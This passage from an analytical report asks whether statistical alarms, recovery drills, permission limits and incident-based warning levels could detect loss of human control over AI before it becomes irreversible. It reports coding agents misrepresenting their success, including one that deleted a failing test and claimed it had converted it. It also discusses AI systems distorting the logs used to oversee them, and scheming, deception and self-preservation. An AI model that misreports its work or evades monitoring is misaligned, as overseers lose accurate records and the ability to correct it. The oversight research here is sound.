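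That average hides large differences. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Checking a training run is partly supervision, so AI may take over some supervision before it takes over the most difficult coding. If it does, a company could still employ many skilled programmers after losing the people who used to notice when something went wrong.

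### Seven months against one minute

The fourth premise is that observers can tell the signal from noise. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Monthly figures for that period would provide only seven measurements. The drone study used 500 measurements a second, or about 30,000 per one-minute flight. It calculated autocorrelation over windows of 300 measurements, which would take 25 years to collect at one a month.

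The seven measurements would also show little besides the trend. If growth was steady, the share doubled at least every five or six weeks, and two more doublings would take it past 100 percent. An analyst would have to look for slow recovery in small fluctuations around a steep curve, and the result would depend on how the analyst drew the curve.

The signal may be small. In the pendulum simulation, doubling the toppling force raised autocorrelation by only 0.05. Reducing the random error of one estimate to half that increase would take about 720 measurements. Collecting them would take seven seconds in the simulation, which ran at 100 steps a second, but 60 years in an office that reports monthly.

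More frequent measurement helps only when people correct errors quickly. If they typically need a day to correct an error, seven months of continuous data would be enough to estimate the recovery rate to within about 10 percent. If they need a month, the estimate would be uncertain by about half, because the record would be only about seven times as long as a recovery. Global Tipping Points reports that satellite readings of soil moisture every 3.5 days were better for detecting an approaching food crisis than data sets with longer gaps. But the kinds of control that matter most, such as changing a supplier or retraining staff, take months or years.

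On present data, the fourth premise fails for whole companies and societies. It could hold for a single office that makes many quick corrections under stable conditions, or for an organisation that runs regular drills.

Stable conditions are rare because suppliers keep replacing their models. An office that gets a new model every three months has about 13 weekly measurements for each one, and a baseline from one model may not hold for the next. The drone researchers found that such a change can matter a lot. A similar drone with different control software could still hover at 55 percent damage, well beyond the level at which the first one lost control. A monitor could treat each replacement as a push to the system and time how long overrides take to settle, but the size of each push would be unknown, and each would also change the system being tested.

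A comparison group would help to separate slowing from such changes. The drone researchers had 50 undamaged flights and Carpenter and colleagues had a second lake, but there is no second society with the same history and no AI. Global Tipping Points notes that even two communities in one country differ in power structures, access to information and ability to adapt. Comparison is easier within an agency, where managers could choose at random which offices adopt a new system first, then compare drill results in both groups.

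Outsiders also lack much of the data that companies have. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Access to this evidence alone would not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

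### Data that the AI systems produce

AI agents often write the logs and summaries from which people would judge their performance, whereas a drone cannot alter the record of its own rotor speeds. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 percent of them, the agent severely misrepresented its success. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

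If 4 percent of sessions fail, and the 2 percent with misleading reports all conceal failures, half of the failures disappear from the record. The effect on early-warning indicators depends on how the false reports are distributed. False reports scattered at random would add noise and lower the autocorrelation. If agents misreported more when they were in difficulty, the recorded surges of errors would be smaller and shorter, which would look like fast recovery.

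An agent that learned to write reassuring summaries because users liked them would distort the data just as much as one that intended to deceive. AI systems may also help produce the measures of delegation, as when Anthropic used its own models' ratings to arrive at the figure of 26 percent. That may be the only practical way to classify so much work, but errors in the ratings could change as the models change, and this could be mistaken for a trend in delegation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow people to catch an AI agent's undesirable actions are weakening.

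Some records are harder for an AI system to distort. Claimants can complain to a separate office, and human auditors can draw their own random sample of decisions and check them against the original documents. The results of a switch-off drill are even harder to distort, because the system is off while the caseworkers do its job, and a supervisor can time them with a watch. But a drill tests only whether people can take over, not whether they would notice in time that they needed to.

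## Could a trigger act before the point of no return?

The fifth premise is that when an alarm goes off, there is still enough time to act and someone able to do so. If officials start discussing their response only then, they use up some of that time. A trigger avoids this delay by specifying in advance what action is required when an indicator crosses a set level.

### What a trigger has to specify

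For the benefits agency, the indicator might be how many days a regional office takes to return to normal output in a switch-off drill, and the level might be three days. If an office takes longer, the agency must stop handing new kinds of claims to the AI system and, within a month, move ten people back to deciding claims. The chief executive must give the order, but the state auditor may give it if the chief executive does not. The restriction ends when the office recovers in under two and a half days in three drills in a row.

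The release level is lower than the alarm level because, if both were three days, an office that usually took about three days would go in and out of restriction with every drill. Without any release condition, one false alarm would restrict the office permanently, and managers would have a strong reason to avoid drills.

Banking regulators already have something close to such a trigger in the credit gap, which has a set level at which a stated amount of extra capital is called for. Nothing so definite exists for loss of human control. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, lists as open questions which minor AI incidents warn of serious ones and what interventions those incidents should trigger.

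### Faster alarms and false alarms

Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, tested a simple alarm rule on a simulated lake. Each year, the alarm went off if the newest spike in an indicator exceeded the average of the previous 20 by more than F standard deviations. A low F gives earlier warnings but more false ones. To choose F, they added the percentage of simulations in which the alarm came before it was needed to five times the percentage in which it came too late. A score of 30 could therefore mean 30 percent premature alarms or 6 percent late ones. They call the factor of five arbitrary, but anyone who sets an alarm level weighs late alarms against premature ones, even if unintentionally.

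A detection curve plots the share of real dangers detected against the rate of false alarms, for every possible alarm level. For a useless indicator, the curve is a straight diagonal because detections and false alarms rise at the same rate. Boettiger and Hastings studied this trade-off in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), focusing on systems that nobody can model in detail. Human control is such a system, so an agency would have to estimate its own curve from experience.

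Combining successive readings can speed up an alarm without causing more false ones. Statisticians call this quickest detection. One standard version keeps a running total S:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − 0.5)

Here z is how many standard deviations the latest reading lies above normal. Ordinary readings keep S near zero, and a run of slightly high ones pushes it up. Suppose the agency holds one drill a month, recovery normally takes two days, and the standard deviation is 0.6 days. If recovery permanently slows to 2.6 days, an alarm set at S = 4 goes off after about eight drills on average. If recovery times stay normal, it gives a false alarm about once in 336 drills, or every 28 years.

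An alarm based only on the latest drill would need a threshold of about 2.75 standard deviations to give equally few false alarms, and it would then take about 25 drills to detect the same change. Raising the running total's alarm level from 4 to 5 would delay detection to about ten drills and lengthen the time between false alarms to about 78 years. These figures assume that random variation is independent from one drill to the next.

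### How much an alarm should change a decision

Suppose that 5 percent of agencies like this one will lose control of their AI systems unless someone acts. An indicator detects 70 percent of those cases and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of the others. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Out of 1,000 agencies, 50 are in danger, and 35 of them get an alarm. So do 190 of the 950 safe ones. Only 35 of the 225 alarms are correct, so the danger after an alarm is about 16 percent. Of the 775 agencies that get no alarm, 15 are in danger, or 1.9 percent. In general, if p is the danger beforehand, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

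danger after an alarm = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Whether to act also depends on how harmful losing control would be compared with acting. If acting always prevents the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of losing control is greater than the harm from acting divided by the harm from losing control. If losing control is 50 times as harmful as acting, the threshold is 2 percent, and the agency should act only after an alarm. If losing control is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is 1 percent, and the agency should act whether or not there is an alarm.

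The table shows the average cost per agency of three policies, counting the cost of acting as 1.

| Cost of losing control | Never act | Act only after an alarm | Always act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.73 | 1 |

The indicator improves the decision only if losing control is between about 6 and 52 times as harmful as acting. At 20 times, following the indicator roughly halves the overall harm. At 50 times, following it is still technically the best policy, but it reduces the harm by almost nothing compared with always acting.

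The harm from a permanent loss of human control could easily be more than 100 times the cost of keeping a trained team of caseworkers. An agency that accepts the 5 percent estimate should therefore keep the team now rather than wait for an alarm. Triggers are most useful for expensive actions, such as taking the whole AI system out of service, because the ratio of harm to cost is lower and an agency could reasonably base its decision on an alarm.

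A weaker indicator is useful in far fewer cases. O'Brien and colleagues found that one method had 62 percent detection and 51 percent false alarms on monthly lake data. At those rates, an alarm would raise the estimated danger only from 5 to 6 percent, and the absence of one would lower it only to 3.9 percent. Such an indicator could change the decision only if losing control were roughly 17 to 25 times as bad as acting. The fourth premise, that observers can tell signal from noise at a tolerable rate of false alarms, therefore depends partly on what the alarm requires people to do.

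All of this assumes that action fully prevents the loss. If it worked only one time in ten, the agency in the 50-to-1 case would be justified in acting only if the danger were above 20 percent, and even an alarm would not be enough. An alarm may therefore come so late that acting on it is no longer justified, because the action is too unlikely to work.

### Detection, decision and reversal

For an alarm to come in time, three delays have to fit between the start of the slowing and the point of no return:

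detection + decision + reversal < time available

Detection is the time until the indicator crosses its alarm level, and decision is the time from the alarm to the first action. Reversal is the time needed to put in place the part of the remedy that must be there before the point of no return. The lead time must be at least as long as decision and reversal combined.

Suppose recovery in the agency's offices starts to slow 24 months before the last experienced caseworker retires. With monthly drills, detection takes about eight months. The minister needs six months to find the money, and the agency needs another six to hire trainees and persuade a caseworker to postpone retirement and teach them. The total is 20 months, so the three years of training can begin in time. With quarterly drills, detection alone would take about 25 months, by which time the last experienced caseworker would have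 retired.

A trigger shortens only the time taken to decide, but that can still matter a great deal. *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) describes a simulation of a polluted lake and the people managing it, in which late policy responses and slow implementation strongly affected how long restoration took.

Reversal often takes the longest of the three. In 2009, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock used a model of a lake fishery to ask whether alarms come early enough to prevent a shift. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that if anglers were catching too many predatory fish, cutting the catch could prevent a permanent change even ten years into the shift. If the cause was building along the shore, which removes the fallen trees where young fish hide, restoration had to start at least 45 years before the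 shift.

The indicators in that model rose sharply only once the shift had begun. *Turning back from the brink* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2010) explains that the warning could therefore help only if people were able to change the cause quickly and did so immediately. Biggs and colleagues suggested that researchers define critical indicator levels at which managers should act, instead of looking for a change in the indicator.

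Contamin and Ellison found a similar contrast between phosphorus from a factory pipe and phosphorus from farmland, where the soil stores it and releases it for years. They compared a slow response, in which managers did nothing for ten years and then took fifty to halve the pollution, with a fast one, in which managers ended it within two years. Even the slow response prevented a shift caused by the factory if managers had 30 years' warning, and the best indicators were reliable up to 40 years ahead. For farmland, the fast response needed at least 35 years' warning and the slow one at least 70, but the same indicators were reliable only about five years ahead.

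Control over AI systems also has fast and slow parts. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI stated that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to give the order. Even an instant halt restores control only if people can do without the model. Halting a research model delays some research, but halting a model that decides benefit claims stops the payments unless caseworkers can take over. If the workforce has lost its skills, those skills are a slow part, like the phosphorus in the soil, because no order can restore them within a week.

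### An alarm that came in time

The best evidence that a trigger can work comes from a small lake in Michigan. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) reports an experiment in which Michael Pace and colleagues gradually added nutrients to the lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae). They stopped when the indicators crossed boundaries set in advance. For comparison, they kept enriching a second lake and left a third alone.

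UVA Today's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* reports that algal growth there soon declined and conditions became similar to those in the untreated lake. A large bloom formed in the lake that they continued to enrich. Carpenter, who also worked on the experiment, said in PBS Wisconsin's *Study shows possible way to head off algal blooms* that the warnings came two to about six weeks before a bloom.

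All three delays fitted into the time available, so this case directly supports the fifth premise. But deciding and reversing course were almost as easy as they could be, because the researchers who watched the indicators also controlled the nutrients. They had nobody to persuade and could stop at once. Pace said warnings could help manage blooms if people can quickly cut the nutrients or treat the algae, but that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

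Lead times also vary widely. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six cases in which researchers added nutrients to a whole lake, five of which led to blooms. One bloom came without warning, and warnings for the other four came 1 to 61 days ahead. A manager who needed two weeks to stop the nutrients could not have relied on these warnings.

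The choice of indicator can prevent a false alarm. Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015), in *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, added nutrients to two lakes and set the alarm to go off when an indicator rose two standard deviations above its level in an untreated lake. Peter Lake bloomed after 70 days, and both autocorrelation and standard deviation had risen more than 55 days earlier. In Tuesday Lake, autocorrelation rose after about 14 days, but no bloom followed. Standard deviation did not rise significantly there until day 80, so a rule requiring both indicators to rise would have avoided a false alarm for more than two months. But that rule would miss any danger that only one of the indicators shows.

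### Crossing the tipping point and coming back

An alarm can still come in time after the system has crossed its tipping point. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues showed in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (2021) that a system can cross a threshold and still return if the time it spends beyond the threshold is short compared with the time the system takes to respond.

The equation dx/dt = μ − x² shows how much time people have to act after a tipping point is crossed. Suppose the system rests at x = 0.5 with μ = 0.25, and a jump in pressure lowers μ to −0.25. No stable state exists any more, so x starts to fall. If people bring μ back to 0.25 within 3.1 units of time, x is still above −0.5, the edge of the restored basin, and the system recovers. If μ had fallen only to −0.01, they would have had about 27 units.

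The time to act also depends on how strong the remedy is. After the jump to μ = −0.25, people who can bring μ back only to 0.01 have 2.0 units of time, while people who can raise it to 1 have 3.8. Anything that weakens the remedy therefore makes the point of no return come earlier, even if the tipping point stays the same.

An agency could hand nearly all its claims to AI during an epidemic and take them back six months later if it still employed its caseworkers. If it had dismissed them in the second month, the same delegation would be much harder to reverse. But nobody should plan to overshoot a tipping point whose position is unknown, and it is uncertain whether human control has one at all.

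### Limits on delegation and permissions

The simplest alternative to a trigger based on critical slowing down is a fixed limit on delegation, such as a rule that AI may decide no more than 80 percent of claims. Such a limit does not require a long data record and can take effect years before the system's recovery from disturbances slows.

Choosing the right number is hard, however. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the share of tasks that someone as skilled as the AI could safely delegate fell from 33 to 5 percent as the AI improved, so a limit of 20 percent would have been safe at first and dangerous later. A limit may also prevent harmless uses. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may still be able to replace the systems and revise the arrangement. Staff could also appear to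 stay within the limit by approving AI decisions unread and recording them as their own.

Stix and colleagues propose limits on what an AI system can do, whatever share of the work it performs. They would restrict the settings in which it operates, the tools and connections it can use, and the actions it may take without further approval. For example, a system that assesses claims might be allowed to read bank details but not change them, which is the kind of rule an auditor can check in an afternoon.

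These limits address a danger that recovery times would miss. In the state of vulnerability described earlier, only a catalyst is needed for people to lose control. Stix and colleagues write that the catalyst could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Solving misalignment would therefore not remove the danger.

They also argue that every change in a system or its surroundings creates a new chance of disaster. If each change carried a 1 percent risk, the total risk after 50 changes would be about 40 percent. This is a reason to tie checks to changes, such as a new model or permission, as well as to calendar dates. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, similarly recommends regular audits and set procedures for managing change,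 because a control system can become inadequate long before anything fails.

Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last. Wider permissions make AI systems more useful, competitors will grant them, and future systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant more. They think society will probably still reach a state of vulnerability eventually. Limits that hold for a few years would still leave time to train people and have them practise taking over from the AI systems.

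### Recovery drills with a pass mark

A scheduled drill with a pass mark tests directly whether people can take over. The agency can base the pass mark on what claimants need. If claimants can manage for a week without payments, for example, three days is a cautious limit on an office's recovery time. This is the kind of critical level that Biggs and colleagues asked for, and it does not depend on whether a tipping point exists.

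A trigger set at a fixed mark can also catch an office that has always been too slow, which a trigger based on a trend would miss because nothing is getting worse. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that, for AI in general, an unchanged gap between what AI can do and what people can control may already be unsafe.

Suppose healthy offices take two days on average and endangered ones take four, with a standard deviation of 30 percent of the mean in both groups. If the pass mark is three days, about 80 percent of endangered offices and 5 percent of healthy ones will fail a single drill. If 5 percent of offices are endangered, an office that fails has about a 47 percent chance of being endangered, compared with 16 percent after an alarm in the earlier example. The drill does better here largely because the two groups' times are so far apart, and the difference may be less clear in real offices.

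Slowing could still be a useful reason to hold an extra drill. If an alarm of the earlier kind raised the danger to 16 percent, a failed drill would raise it further to about 75 percent, and a passed drill would lower it to about 4 percent. These figures assume that errors in the alarm and the drill are independent, which would not be true if the same busy month caused both. A false alarm would lead to only one extra drill, so people would have less reason to start ignoring alarms.

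A drill cannot replace limits on permissions, because an office that can take its work back from an AI system within two days may still let that system move money without approval.

### Warning levels based on incidents

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels similar to those for terrorism. The report, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

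| Level | What people have observed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None of the behaviours |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated cases in real use, or several studies that agree on one behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across real uses, or two behaviours together |
| 4 | Widespread cases, three behaviours together, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm on a large scale |

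This scheme could respond when a single AI system begins to resist correction, a change that probably wouldn't show up in a record of recovery times. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they write that all seven behaviours have appeared in controlled experiments, academic research and real use, which would mean the current level is already above Level 1.

The scheme is incomplete as a trigger because it doesn't specify what actions each level requires or who must take them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include a threshold above which nobody can return the systems to a safe state without destructive measures, so the required action would have to come below it. They warn that systems may already be in large-scale use by Level 4, and that at critical levels people may have too little time to contain them after detection. A usable version would attach the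 most important actions to Levels 2 and 3.

Trigger levels based on incidents also depend on how many systems are in use and how carefully people look for problems. If companies run ten times as many AI agents and the rate of misbehaviour stays the same, the number of incidents rises tenfold. If they stop investigating, the reported number falls. Reporting incidents per million tasks, together with how many tasks someone actually checked, would help separate these effects from a real change in behaviour.

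### When no alarm goes off

With any trigger, people may be tempted to treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety. In the earlier example, a year without a warning lowered the probability that an agency was in danger from 5 to 1.9 percent. That is useful, but 15 of the 50 endangered agencies still received no warning. A second year without one would lower the probability further only if the indicator could detect those remaining cases. If all 15 face a sudden takeover by a single system, more years of normal recovery times would provide no information about that risk.

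Stix and colleagues describe a related problem they call suspended loss of control, in which a disaster is on its way but has not happened, perhaps because safeguards are holding or because the AI system is still gathering resources. People may not know whether they are in this situation, or what is preventing the disaster. Since nothing has gone wrong, they might remove the one safeguard that is preventing it.

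An agency can avoid some of this. It can count a missed drill as a failed one, so that nobody can prevent an alarm by skipping drills. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* treats the absence of audits as a weak warning signal. The agency can also test the alarm, for example by secretly withdrawing half the caseworkers from one drill and checking whether the slower recovery sets it off. And it can rule that a silent alarm never justifies loosening another safeguard, such as a limit on permissions.

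### When the people due to act have lost control

The people who must respond to the alarm may depend on AI as much as the office that sets it off. A minister might rely on AI-written briefings to judge whether the alarm is real, or might have no staff left to replace the system. A trigger that works only if the minister acts would then fail when it was most needed.

A partial remedy is to make restriction the default. The AI system's permission to decide claims could expire every year unless the agency passes its drills, so that keeping the system, rather than restricting it, would require a decision. An auditor with separate staff, data and funding could certify the results. This protects against inattention and delay, but not against dependence on the system. If the caseworkers could no longer take over, letting the permission expire would stop the payments, and almost any minister would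 renew it.

The rule's first step should therefore be to block further delegation while doing so is only inconvenient. If an agency fails a drill when AI decides 40 percent of its claims, it can hold the share there and retrain people. If it fails at 95 percent, its only option may be to ask its supplier for help.

An outside auditor can help a single agency, but no auditor is outside society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments, companies and cultural institutions to become dependent on AI together, each adding to the pressure on the others. The legislature responsible for enforcing the trigger might by then depend on tax revenue from AI companies, and it could lawfully repeal the trigger before any alarm went off.
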